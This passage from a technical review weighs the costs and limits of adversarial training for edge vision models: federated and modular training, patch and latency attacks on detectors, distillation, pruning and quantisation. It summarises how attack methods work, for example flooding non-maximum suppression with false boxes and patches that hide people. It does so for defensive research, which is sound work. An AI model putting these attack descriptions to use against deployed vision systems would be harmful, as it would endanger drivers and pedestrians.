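Robust training still takes extra computation with either remedy. Pan's method needs three forward passes per step. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.2% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, 0.25 points above the multi-step reference with roughly half the computation. The reset also needs a sound average to return to, and it failed with plain FGSM training, where the average drifted along with the weights.

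A developer who doesn't test against a strong attack could ship a collapsed model without noticing. In Pan's experiment, accuracy against a weak 3-step attack rose to 86% during the collapse, so the model would have looked excellent in a quick check.

### When a data centre does the training

For most edge products, the manufacturer spreads the cost of one training run across every unit sold. Suppose ordinary training costs $10,000. Adversarial training adds $70,000 with a 7-step attack or $100,000 with a 10-step attack, which is 7 or 10 cents per car in a fleet of a million. A company that sells 500 drones would pay an extra $140 to $200 per drone, though single-step training would cut this to about $20. Trial runs multiply these costs, as does each new version that needs full retraining.

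These devices never run the attack used in adversarial training. The objection from Chattopadhyay and colleagues that such training is impractical on devices with little computing power therefore does not apply to these products.

Adversarial training has two drawbacks that affect the device itself. One is lower accuracy on unaltered images. In Shafahi and colleagues' comparison, a model with ordinary training misclassified 5 in 100 unaltered images, while one with 7-step adversarial training misclassified 13. A car encounters unaltered signs every day and may never encounter an attack, so its maker could reasonably decide against adversarial training. The loss of accuracy is probably smaller when ε is smaller, but so is the protection.

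Adversarial training can also lead to a larger model, because a developer can recover some accuracy with a larger network, which then runs on the device for years. On the Jetson AGX Xavier, YOLO-small could slow down to 6.7λ and stay within the 100 ms limit, so there is room for a robust detector several times as large. If a microcontroller's memory is already full, its maker has to accept a less accurate robust model or find a better way to train a small one.

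How many attacks the training has to cover matters too, since a model trained against faint noise may still fail against stickers.

### When the device does the training

On-board limits apply in full when the device itself trains the model. This happens in federated learning and in on-board adaptation, where a device adjusts its model to local conditions such as a new camera or a snowy region. For adversarial training with a 10-step attack, the device's processor must run eleven forward-backward passes for every one in ordinary training.

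Memory is often the harder limit. During inference, a chip can discard a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. Training has to keep each layer's activations, for every image in the batch, until the backward pass reaches that layer. It also stores a gradient for each weight and usually a running average of past gradients.

*FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts the memory for training at 302 MB for VGG16, an older image network, on CIFAR-10, and at 1,130 MB for ResNet34 on larger images. ResNet34 has about 21 million weights, so at four bytes per value, the weights, gradients and running averages take about 260 MB. Most of the rest is probably activations for the batch of 32 images.

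The attack hardly raises this peak, because its steps run one after another and can reuse the same memory. But it greatly increases the delay from a memory shortage, because a device without enough memory has to move data to its storage and back during every pass. If ResNet34 has 224 MB available, about 900 MB has to go out and come back each time. At the 1.5 GB a second that Tang and colleagues list for a Jetson TX2, that takes 1.2 seconds per pass, or 13 seconds per batch with a 10-step attack. A device that trains on 30 batches before reporting to the server would spend more than six minutes just moving data.

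A smaller model would fit, but it would also perform worse. In the *FedProphet* experiments on CIFAR-10, a network that needed a fifth of the memory lost 13 points of clean accuracy and 2 points of robust accuracy. On the larger images, it lost 21 points of clean accuracy and 6 points of robust accuracy.

Leaving adversarial training to the strongest devices does not work well either. *FADE* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) simulated 100 devices training a classifier together. When all of them used adversarial training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 33%. When only 20 did and the rest trained normally, it fell to 19%, because the server averaged the robust updates with ordinary ones.

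### Training one piece at a time

FADE lets weak devices take part by splitting the network into modules of a few layers each. Each module has a small extra output layer that predicts the label from the module's output, so the module has its own loss and can be trained without the layers after it. In each round, a weak device picks one module at random and attacks and trains only that module, while a strong device trains the whole network.

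With four modules, the weakest devices loaded more than 70% fewer weights, and computation fell by up to 75%. When 20% of the devices in a mixed fleet trained the whole network, clean accuracy was 65.5% and robust accuracy was 32.0%, close to the 64.7% and 33.3% from full adversarial training.

However, FADE's memory figure includes weights but not activations, so it can greatly understate the memory needed for training. In *FedProphet*, the first module of VGG16 has two layers with fewer than 40,000 weights, or about 0.15 MB, but needs 55.8 MB to train.

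FedProphet, from the same group, includes activations in its memory count and splits the network into modules that fit. The devices train the modules in order from input to output, freezing each one when it is finished. Each later module trains on the output of the one before it, and the attacker alters that output instead of the pixels. The server compares clean and robust accuracy during training to set how large these alterations may be. Devices with spare memory and time train several modules together, which makes the modules work better with each other.

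With seven modules, FedProphet reduced the memory from 302 to 60 MB for VGG16 and from 1,130 to 224 MB for ResNet34. It was 1.9 to 10.8 times as fast as training the whole network and moving data to storage.

On CIFAR-10, with a balanced mix of devices, the method reached 77.8% clean and 59.2% robust accuracy, compared with 79.7% and 56.8% for the whole network. It did worst on the larger images when most devices were weak, where robust accuracy fell from 19.8% to 14.9%.

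The speeds come from simulated devices that were not very small. The pool of devices for the larger images included graphics chips from gaming laptops, although the simulation left at most a fifth of each chip's memory free for training. The STM32N6 microcontroller has 4.2 MB of memory, a fourteenth of what FedProphet needs for its smaller task.

### Training a small addition to the model

Lorica, a system that Qi and colleagues test on real driving hardware, starts from a large pre-trained vision transformer and freezes its weights. It adds a pair of narrow matrices beside some of the frozen layers, and the product of each pair acts as a correction to its layer. One matrix of each pair stays fixed at its starting values, so the device trains only the other one and a final classifier. For the largest model, the device trains about 1.2 million weights in the added matrices instead of 292 million.

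Each device sends its trained matrices to the server and keeps the classifier, which adapts to local data. The server gives more weight to updates that resemble many others and discards extreme ones, since a hostile participant could upload anything. In a second phase, each device trains a few selected layers on unaltered images to recover clean accuracy. Ordinary training of the wrong layers reduces robustness, so a device that keeps adapting its model without selecting layers carefully could gradually undo the developer's adversarial training.

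The table compares Lorica with ordinary federated adversarial training of the whole model, both on a Jetson AGX Orin. The times are per epoch, and the upload ran over a fast local network.

| Vision transformer | Memory, whole model → Lorica | Training time | Upload time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ViT-T) | 1.0 → 0.6 GB | 990 → 770 s | 1.2 → 0.8 s |
| Medium (ViT-B) | 4.9 → 2.7 GB | 1,130 → 800 s | 13.8 → 0.7 s |
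| Large (ViT-L) | 11.4 → 5.4 GB | 2,410 → 1,380 s | 48.2 → 0.9 s |

This board has enough memory, with 32 GB in the version that Qi and colleagues used, but time and energy are larger problems. Their protocol for the large model has 50 rounds of 5 epochs each. At the measured speeds, one Orin would need four days to train with Lorica and seven to train the whole model. At an assumed 50 W, that is 4.8 or 8.4 kWh. An electric car that uses 20 kWh per 100 km would lose a total of 24 or 42 km of range, spread over the training period.

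With the default 10-step attack, roughly nine tenths of the training energy goes into building adversarial examples. A car can train while parked and plugged in, but a camera with a 50 watt-hour battery would run out of power before finishing five epochs of even the small model.

All federated learning needs bandwidth to exchange updates, but it needs more for the larger models that help with robustness. At four bytes per weight, an update of the whole large model is 1.2 GB and takes 16 minutes to upload at an assumed 10 megabits a second. Lorica's matrices are 4.6 MB and take four seconds. At the dollar per gigabyte assumed earlier, uploads over 50 rounds cost $58 per car for the whole model and 23 cents with Lorica.

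Lorica's accuracy is less convincing than its efficiency. On German traffic signs, the medium model had a robust accuracy of 74% against PGD, four points above the best general method in the comparison. But its clean accuracy was 82%, and a car cannot rely on a classifier that misclassifies nearly one in five unaltered signs. The experiments also split the data among only 15 devices, far fewer than a real fleet would have.

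Federated learning also gives the weights to every participant, including any who want to attack the others. Pelta, a defence for this setting, uses a TEE to hide part of the model from the device's owner.

A manufacturer can often avoid adversarial training on the device by collecting examples from the devices and training centrally. A thousand compressed 0.5 MB photographs take up 500 MB, less than half the size of one full update of the large transformer. The main reasons to train on the device are privacy and local adaptation. For a shared sign detector in cars whose owners have agreed to send pictures, neither reason justifies days of adversarial training on every car.

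## Why adversarial training does not cover every attack

A data centre has the computing power for many rounds of adversarial training, but each round protects mainly against the kinds of attack it includes. In Mądry and colleagues' formula, training lowers the loss only for changes to the input that belong to an allowed set S. If S contains only stickers on stop signs, the training does not cover an attack that uses a patterned jacket.

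### What "comprehensive" means

People who call comprehensive adversarial training impractical rarely define "comprehensive". For a car's object detector, the following definition is workable. The developer writes a list Z of attacks and chooses two limits, r and c. The detector is comprehensively robust if

- for every attack in Z, the attack success rate is at most r
- for every attack in Z, the slowest answer still meets the deadline
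- clean accuracy is at least c

The list of attacks used in training has to cover every class of object the car must not miss, patches of different shapes and textures, and different lighting. It also has to cover changes to the whole image, such as noise or a semi-transparent film, and attacks that slow the detector down.

Training against a finite list of attacks cannot guarantee protection against unknown ones, such as those invented next year, however much computing is used. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains image classifiers against one kind of noise and tests them on 23 kinds of altered image, 12 of them adversarial, because deployed systems face "diverse, unknown and evolving" changes.

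The definition requires every attack to stay below the limit because an average can hide a weakness. *Generalist++* (2025), for instance, reports "union robustness", the average of a classifier's accuracy under two kinds of noise. A model with 80% accuracy under one kind and 20% under the other would score 50%, but an attacker who can choose the noise would succeed on at least 80% of images.

Defending against even a short list of attacks takes a lot of work. For example, a carmaker might want to protect four classes (stop signs, traffic lights, people and cars) against four types of attack (patches, full-surface textures, semi-transparent overlays and faint noise) in three lighting conditions. It might also sell two sizes of detector, update each four times a year, and use three different driving computers.

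| Work per year | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors to release | 2 × 4 | 8 |
| Training runs, if one run covers everything | 8 × 1 | 8 |
| Training runs, if each pair of class and attack needs its own | 8 × 4 × 4 | 128 |
| Accuracy tests | 8 × 4 × 4 × 3 | 384 |
| Accuracy tests repeated on every computer | 384 × 3 | 1,152 |

Separate training runs would also produce 16 specialised detectors per release. Running all of them on each image would take 16λ, far above the 6.7λ that fits within 100 ms on the Jetson AGX Xavier. A single detector therefore has to learn to resist every attack on the list.

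The number of combinations also multiplies for researchers. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study called EVADE, which covered four attacks, 15 models from the YOLO family of detectors, seven hardware platforms and three file formats. These make 1,260 possible combinations, before counting data sets and defences. The EVADE team generated 114 attacked data sets, timed one processing step on each hardware platform and calculated the rest of the timings.

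### Trained on stop signs, tested on people

Wu and colleagues measured how well adversarial training protects against attacks not used in training. They trained YOLO-small on stop signs with patches, then tested it on ten attacks against four object classes. The table gives attack success rates.

| Object | Attack | Ordinary detector | Trained on stop-sign patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | RP2 | 70.1% | 15.3% |
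| Stop sign | FTE | 85.1% | 18.7% |
| Stop sign | SysAdv | 72.8% | 19.0% |
| Stop sign | SysAdv, smooth texture | 37.5% | 9.3% |
| Person | Rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% |
| Person | Square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% |
| Traffic light | Patch the size of the light | 44.3% | 23.4% |
| Traffic light | Wider patch | 72.9% | 48.3% |
| Car | Patch in a fixed place | 91.3% | 61.4% |
| Car | Patch in any place | 86.8% | 50.4% |

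The training worked well on stop signs, including against a smooth patch that looks quite different from the others. It helped somewhat with traffic lights and cars, although attacks on cars still succeeded more than half the time. It did not help with people, and the square patch became slightly more effective.

These results probably overstate how well adversarial training works, because the researchers optimised the patches against the ordinary detector. An adaptive attacker would optimise them against the retrained detector and probably hide more than 19% of stop signs.

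Protecting one class also slightly reduced the detector's overall accuracy on unaltered images. mAP50, the usual accuracy score for detectors, averages over all classes and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 50%. It fell from 0.562 to 0.539. A second detector, trained on patches worn by people, lost the same amount.

In another test, the attack covered the whole stop sign with a semi-transparent pattern. At opacities up to 30%, the detector trained on solid stop-sign patches did worse than the randomised detector that Wu and colleagues propose. The detector trained on people did worse still, since neither the object nor the type of attack matched its training. At higher opacities, the pattern distorted the sign so much that every detector performed poorly.

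Wu and colleagues have an interest in showing the weaknesses of a rival method, but they also report where it works. In an outdoor test with a printed patch on a real stop sign, the detector trained on stop signs performed about as well as theirs. That detector may be enough for a manufacturer worried only about stop signs.

### New patches for every new detector

An attacker can also respond to adversarial training with a new patch of the same kind. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested this in rounds, using a YOLOv10 detector and patches that hide people from it. In each round, they optimised new patches against the current detector, then trained a new detector on images with those patches. For the next round, they started again from patches of random colours and optimised them against the new detector.

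Each person in the training images had a 25% chance of having a patch pasted on them. With too few patches, the detector learns little about resisting them, but with too many, it can learn to treat them as part of a person and report people who aren't there.

When each round used only the newest patches, the detectors became less robust to earlier ones. With three new patches per round, each detector did worse than its predecessor against the patches its predecessor had trained on. Keeping all the old patches in the training data fixed this, but newer patches still lowered accuracy. Training only partly restored accuracy to the level measured with plain grey squares covering the same areas. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not sufficient, though they tested only one class and a few rounds.

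Training on varied patches seems to help more than training on many similar ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) finds that defences trained on a narrow range of patches generalise poorly. After retraining on a wide collection, a defence that locates and removes patches also worked better against types that were not in its training data. However, training on varied patches still assumes that the attacker's goal is fixed. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on one attack objective, one limit on the size of the change and one detection loss, and a new attack can alter any of these.

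### Attacks on speed

A latency attack has a different goal, which is to make the answer late. A detector first proposes many candidate boxes, often several for the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates:

1. Discard candidates with low confidence.
2. Keep the remaining candidate with the highest confidence.
3. Delete every other candidate that overlaps it by more than a set amount.
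4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no candidates are left.

In the worst case, NMS compares every candidate with every other, so n candidates need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. The attacker alters the image so that thousands of patches of empty road or sky look like objects. One attack that Gu and colleagues describe raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000, which raises the maximum number of comparisons from 5,050 to about 180 million. A desktop graphics card does many comparisons at once, so its total time per image rose only from 15 to 41 ms. Edge devices have less spare computing capacity to handle so many candidates, and *Overload* (2023) presents an attack designed specifically for them.

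Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, use adversarial training against attacks that flood an object detector with false objects. They found that background areas turn into false objects more easily than areas that already contain an object. Their training attack therefore changes mostly the background, which leaves the real objects clearer. It tries to raise the detector's objectness score, its confidence that a box contains any object.

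The method also takes account of the device. If the detector's network takes time T₀ and the deadline is T, the number of candidates n has to satisfy

α · n² / S + β · n / B < T − T₀

Here S is how fast the device compares boxes, B is the bandwidth between its main processor and its GPU, and α and β are constants that the developer measures. Training continues until the number of candidates stays within this limit under attack. A slower board has a lower limit and may need different training, so the three driving computers in the worked count could need 24 training runs instead of 8. The carmaker could avoid this by training for the slowest computer and using the result on all three.

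On a Jetson Orin NX, the defence raised processing speed under attack from 13 to 43 images a second. More detailed timings with the *Overload* attack show how much the results depend on the detector and the board.

| Detector and board | No attack | Ordinary detector under attack | Defended detector under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, Orin NX | 19 ms | 88 ms (4.6λ) | 20 ms |
| YOLOv5s, Xavier NX | 31 ms | 419 ms (13.6λ) | 31 ms |
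| YOLOv8s, Orin NX | 18 ms | 22 ms (1.2λ) | 18 ms |
| YOLOv8s, Xavier NX | 42 ms | 46 ms (1.1λ) | 40 ms |

The newer YOLOv8s barely slows down even without the defence. One likely reason is the number of candidates passed to NMS, which Gu and colleagues put at up to 8,000 for YOLOv8 and up to 25,000 for YOLOv5. At those limits, YOLOv8 needs about a tenth as many pairwise comparisons. Limiting the candidates is much simpler than retraining, although a low limit can discard real objects in a crowd. The limit must apply before NMS, because limiting the number of boxes NMS outputs, as many systems do, does not reduce its computation.

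But the false objects also ruin accuracy. On everyday photographs, the attack cut the mAP50 of the ordinary YOLOv8s from 82.5% to 7.7%, while the defended version still scored 66.5% under attack. Limiting the number of candidates would have kept the detector fast, but its detections might still have been unusable.

The defence greatly reduces accuracy on driving scenes when there is no attack. On the Berkeley DeepDrive images, the mAP50 of YOLOv5s fell from 50.7% to 34.6%. Two older forms of adversarial training did about as badly. Few carmakers would accept that loss on every journey to prevent a rare attack.

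The threat may also be smaller than the early papers suggest. In EVADE, latency attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, so an attacker has to know exactly which detector a car uses. EVADE also calculates that the attacks could not use up a time budget of 100 to 500 ms when NMS runs on a GPU. That conflicts with the 419 ms that Wang and colleagues measured on the Xavier NX. Gu and colleagues point out that results depend heavily on settings such as the confidence threshold, which the original attack papers did not state.

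Most latency attacks alter the digital image, which requires access to the camera's data, but some use a projector instead. Gu and colleagues cite a projector attack that delayed a driving system by an average of 2.5 seconds and caused collisions in 97% of simulated drives.

Some newer detectors have no NMS step, and Wang and colleagues found that two of them took about the same time however many objects an image contained. *TrackFlood* (2026) attacks the next stage, the tracker, which matches each detection to objects from earlier frames. On a Jetson AGX Orin, the detector's running time stayed within 1% of normal. The whole system took at most 1.5 times as long with faint noise and met every 33 ms deadline, but with noise four times as strong it took up to 13.5 times as long and missed them all. A developer who trains only the detector against floods of candidates has not tested the tracker,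 which is the part this attack slows down.

### Training against several attacks at once

Developers can answer the coverage objection by mixing attacks within a single training run. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, combine patches with faint noise over the whole image. For each object in a training image, there is a 50% chance that the method adds a patch:

1. Choose a random place inside the object's box, so that the detector can't use the patch to work out where the box is.
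2. Divide the patch into 64 squares and keep the 32 where a change would affect the loss most.
3. Add noise of at most 4 colour steps to the whole image.
4. Use one backward pass to update the patch, the noise and the model's weights together, as in "free" training.

The researchers then tested whether the detector could find people under three adaptive attacks, each aimed directly at the detector being tested. One was a patch, and the other two, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, were patterns that cover a person's clothes. The training included no such clothes. The table gives AP50, which is mAP50 for a single class. Higher values are better for the defender.

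| Training of the detector | Patch | AdvTexture clothes | AdvCaT clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Square patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Faint noise only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Patches and noise (PBCAT) | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Training on patches alone did not protect against adversarial clothing or even against adaptive patches. Training on faint noise protected better against both, although such noise cannot be printed on clothing. Training on both patches and noise worked best, and accuracy on one set of clean photographs fell only from 96.2% to 95.4%. This is strong evidence that developers need not train separately on every attack.

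Most of the gain from mixing patches with noise came from choosing the most sensitive parts of each patch. With whole square patches plus noise, AP50 against the two kinds of clothes was only 24.9% and 19.5%, lower than with noise alone. When Li and colleagues doubled the patches' width, AP50 against AdvTexture fell from 50.8% to 24.6%.

Generalisation also varied between detectors. With the same method, the FCOS detector reached 55.1% against AdvTexture and 26.0% against AdvCaT, while DN-DETR reached 16.8% against AdvTexture and 56.8% against AdvCaT. A carmaker that changes its detector therefore has to repeat the tests, even if it keeps the training method.

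The PBCAT experiments do not include YOLO, the most common family of detectors in work on edge devices. PBCAT starts from a network that has already had adversarial training on ImageNet, and none was available for YOLO's custom design. Training one would probably take fairly little computing, given how little Wong and colleagues needed for a robust ImageNet classifier.

Other researchers add a second defence instead of training on more attacks. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) blur suspiciously high-contrast areas before the image reaches a detector trained on faint noise. The filter catches strong patterns, and the training handles the weaker ones that an adaptive attacker uses to evade the filter. Against adaptive attacks, the combination raised AP50 by more than 21 points over earlier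 defences, but the filter has to run on every image.

### Coverage and computing power

Li and colleagues trained their main detector in 44 hours on eight graphics cards, or 352 card-hours. At the assumed $1 per card-hour, the carmaker in the worked example would pay about $2,800 a year for 8 such runs and $45,000 for 128. Testing adds to the cost because each accuracy test needs an attack optimised against the new detector. Bayer and colleagues optimised a patch in about 3.5 hours on one card. At that rate, 384 attacks would take 1,344 card-hours and cost about $1,300.

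Even 128 runs would be a minor expense for a carmaker, but staff time is harder to save. If each of the 384 tests also needed an hour on a test track with a printed attack, one crew would be busy for almost ten working weeks.

A poor choice of method can still greatly increase the computation needed for training. Some older methods of training against patches try several positions for every object. With 10 objects in an image, 10 attack steps and 5 candidate positions, one such method needs 10 × 10 × (1 + 5) = 600 passes through the network for each training step, while PBCAT needs one. Each new attack multiplies the computation for such methods, but not for adversarial training in general.

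Wu and colleagues object that nobody can anticipate every attack. This would be true even with unlimited computing power, and it applies equally to a detector in a data centre. It rules out a guarantee against unknown attacks, but PBCAT shows that adversarial training can still give useful protection against some attacks outside the training data. The separate objection that edge devices have too little computing power does not hold for models trained centrally.

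The device's limits affect coverage by restricting the size of the model. Li and colleagues suspect that training collapsed with larger patches partly because the detector had too little capacity and partly because the patches hid too much of the object. The main part of their detector has about 24 million weights, more than three times as many as all of YOLO-small. A smaller detector would probably have to cover fewer of the attacks on the list or lose more accuracy on clean images.

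## Making small models robust

A microcontroller only has room for a small network, and adversarial training alone leaves a small network less robust than a large one. Developers can narrow the gap in three ways, all of which take extra work in the data centre. Distillation trains the small network to imitate a large robust one, pruning removes weights from a large network, and quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits.

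### What a small network loses

In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of classifier on CIFAR-10 with squeeze training, a variant of adversarial training. Against AutoAttack, WideResNet-34-10 (about 46 million weights) reached 54.3% robust accuracy, ResNet-18 (11 million) reached 50.0% and MobileNet-V2 (2.3 million) reached 47.1%. Robust accuracy therefore fell by about 5.5 points for each tenfold reduction in size, nearly the same rate as among Lorica's vision transformers. At one byte per weight, only MobileNet-V2 fits into the 4.2 MB of memory on an STM32N6.

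Squeeze training lowered clean accuracy no more for MobileNet-V2, the smaller network, than for ResNet-18. Compared with ordinary training, both lost about 12 points, with ResNet-18 falling from 95.3% to 83.4% and MobileNet-V2 from 91.8% to 80.1%. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 lost 22 points and MobileNet-V2 lost 17. MobileNet-V2 is at a disadvantage because it starts with lower clean accuracy and gains less robustness.

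A small network has too few weights to represent a robust decision boundary, and the training labels probably make this worse. Training on the label "cat" pushes the network toward full certainty on every altered version of an image, even if the picture is blurred and could show a dog. A large network can learn such cases separately, but a small one has to lose accuracy elsewhere to fit them.

### Learning from a robust teacher

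In distillation, the small network (the student) learns from the probabilities that a large network (the teacher) assigns to all the classes. For a blurred cat, the teacher might give 67% cat, 24% dog and 9% fox, which is an easier target than 100% cat. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the usual formula for these soft outputs:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

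Here zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, and a higher temperature τ spreads the probabilities more evenly. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 87%, 12% and 2% at τ = 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at τ = 2.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

If an attack changes the student's prediction to 30% cat, 60% dog and 10% fox, its divergence from the teacher's prediction in the example is 0.30. If the prediction stays at 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% fox, the divergence is 0.01.

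A common form of robust distillation adds two such terms, one for the clean image x and one for an altered image x′:

loss = a · KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) + (1 − a) · KL(T(x) ‖ S(x′))

T and S are the outputs of the teacher and the student. The training works as follows:

1. Train the teacher with adversarial training, then freeze its weights.
2. Alter each batch of images so as to mislead the student.
3. Run the clean images through the teacher to get its soft outputs.
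4. Adjust the student's weights so that its answers to both the clean and the altered images move towards those outputs.
5. Install only the student on the device.

The teacher has to be robust already. Carlini and Wagner designed stronger attacks that defeated distillation alone, which researchers had hoped would protect a model. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) summarizes later work as showing that robustness comes from adversarial training and distillation passes it on efficiently.

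A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) studies teachers that are very robust themselves but pass on little of that robustness through existing methods. A developer may therefore have to try several teachers.

### How much robustness the student keeps

CGARD, proposed by Li, Liu and colleagues, generates two altered versions of every training image. The first misleads the student model, while the second leaves the teacher model at least as confident of the right class as it is on the clean image. The student learns to match its output on the first version to the teacher's outputs on both, with a weight of 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second.

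With a WideResNet-34-10 teacher at 54.3% robust accuracy, ResNet-18 reached 52.5% and MobileNet-V2 reached 50.9%. Distillation closed slightly more than half of the gap between each student and the teacher. The distilled MobileNet-V2 was also slightly more robust than the ResNet-18 trained with squeeze training, a model about five times as large. The distilled MobileNet-V2 had a clean accuracy of 82.2%, two points higher than without a teacher.

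RSLAD, a distillation method from 2021, had already achieved most of this gain. It reached 51.5% and 50.3% in the same comparison, so five years of refinement added at most one percentage point.

CGARD's search takes ten steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through both networks. The teacher does roughly ten times as much arithmetic per image as ResNet-18, so a training step takes about ten times as much computation as 10-step adversarial training of ResNet-18 alone. The manufacturer does this extra training computation once per model.

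The tests also suggest that hiding the distilled ResNet-18's weights raised its accuracy under attack by about ten points. Its accuracy under PGD was 56.5% when the attacker knew the weights and 66.9% when the attacker built the same attack on a robust WideResNet and transferred it. A different substitute model might have produced a stronger attack, which would make the gain smaller.

### Distillation without the training data

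A manufacturer may license a robust model without getting its training images. *FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains an image generator and distils the teacher on the artificial examples it produces. Its loss has the two-term form above, with five sixths of the weight on the clean term.

On CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher, FERD's ResNet-18 reached 39.3% robust accuracy against AutoAttack and its MobileNet-V2 reached 38.0%. The best earlier data-free method reached 36.4% and 32.6%. CGARD, which uses the real images, does about 13 points better, so a manufacturer has good reason to pay for the training data too.

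These averages hide large differences between classes. FERD's MobileNet-V2 classified only 20.1% of images correctly in its weakest class under AutoAttack. Students tend to be weak in the same classes as their teacher, and distillation widens the gap between classes. To reduce it, FERD generates more images of the weak classes, which raised ResNet-18's worst-class accuracy under PGD from 34.6% to 38.6% but lowered its average clean accuracy by 0.6 points. A carmaker would need to check stop signs and pedestrians separately, because high accuracy on less important classes could produce a good average.

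*AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the roles by using a small ResNet-18 to guide the training of a large WideResNet-34-10. The guide learns from clean images, and the large network learns to produce similar outputs on attacked ones. An extra loss term keeps the guide from becoming too accurate, because that made the large network less robust.

The large network trained with AdaGAT reached 53.9% accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with 52.2% for the earlier guided method and 53.4% for TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training. A developer could therefore use AdaGAT to train the teacher, but it does not produce a small robust model for the device.

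### Removing weights

Pruning usually removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. But a weight that barely affects clean accuracy can still matter for robustness. HYDRA, a 2020 method from Sehwag and colleagues, therefore learns which weights to remove. It gives every weight a score, adjusts the scores to lower the adversarial training loss, keeps the highest-scoring weights and trains them further.

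Removing scattered weights reduces memory by less than the percentage removed, because the device must also store the positions of the weights that remain. If a developer removes 95% of the 46 million weights in WideResNet-34-10, 2.3 million remain. Each needs one byte for its value and about one more for its position, so the total is 4.6 MB, which is still too much for the STM32N6. Many chips also multiply by the zeros that replace the removed weights, so the network runs no faster on them. Removing whole filters makes the network smaller and faster on any chip, but the developer has less choice about which weights to keep.

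In *Lightweight Neural Networks for Adversarial Defense*, Yadulla, Konda and colleagues remove filters and then distil. They remove the most filters from layers whose own predictions differ least from the final one. Before distillation, they discard the images that the teacher gets wrong. They report better robustness than other pruning methods at the same amount of computation, but the paper is unreliable because its abstract describes experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while its methods section describes ImageNet and a smaller version of it.

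### How rounding changes an attack

Quantisation rounds a network's weights, and often its activations, to a small set of values. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for weights to a quarter, and most edge chips calculate faster with 8-bit numbers.

Rounding can remove a small perturbation or enlarge it. Suppose a layer rounds its outputs to the nearest 0.1 and the attacker raises one of them by 0.02. If the output was 0.52, it becomes 0.54, and both round to 0.5, so the attack has no effect. If it was 0.54, it becomes 0.56, and the rounded output rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which is five times the attacker's original change.

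Perturbations tend to grow as they pass through a network's layers, so in the deep layers of a quantised model they often cross a rounding boundary. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) found that ordinary quantised models were less robust than the full-precision version, by 9.1 points even in the best case. With a training penalty that keeps layers from enlarging small changes, the quantised models became more robust than the full-precision one. These figures come from FGSM, a single-step attack, and stronger attacks might give a different result.

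The number of bits used in training also affects robustness. According to *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), a network trained on adversarial patches at one precision overfits to that precision. The paper proposes choosing 32, 8, 5, 4 or 2 bits at random for each training step. This could help a manufacturer that sells one model for several chips.

### When rounding hides the gradient

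Rounding also makes robustness harder to measure. A rounded value stays constant and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attacks such as PGD, which use the gradient to choose each step, therefore cannot find the adversarial examples that still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found a related problem in networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1. Without adversarial training, a ResNet-18 of this kind seemed to have 27% robust accuracy against PGD, while the ordinary version had 0%. Running PGD with 20 random restarts lowered the 27% only to 18%.

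The cause was the model's extreme confidence. The attack's gradient is proportional to the difference between 1 and the model's probability for the right class. With two classes and a score gap of 30, this difference is about 10⁻¹³, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If the attacker divides the scores by 10, the gap is 3 and the difference is about 0.05, enough for a useful gradient. This scaling does not change which class has the highest score, so the attack is still on the same model. With the scaling, robust accuracy fell to 0%. For a VGG-16 network with rounded weights and activations, it fell from 78% to 0.01%.

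The effect of rounding depends on which part of the network is rounded. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) found masking when activations were rounded but no apparent robustness when only weights were rounded. Gupta and Ajanthan found false robustness with rounded weights alone, but they attribute it to the extreme scores.

A developer can detect masking by building an attack on the full-precision version of the model and transferring it to the quantised one. If the transferred attack works better than a direct one, as it did for Gupta and Ajanthan, the direct result is misleading. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) reports that transferred attacks are often more successful against quantised models than against full-precision ones. Adversarial training does not prevent the transfer. *David and Goliath* (2024), a study of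 very small devices, found that training-based defences hardly changed how well attacks transferred from 32-bit models to 16-bit and 8-bit ones.

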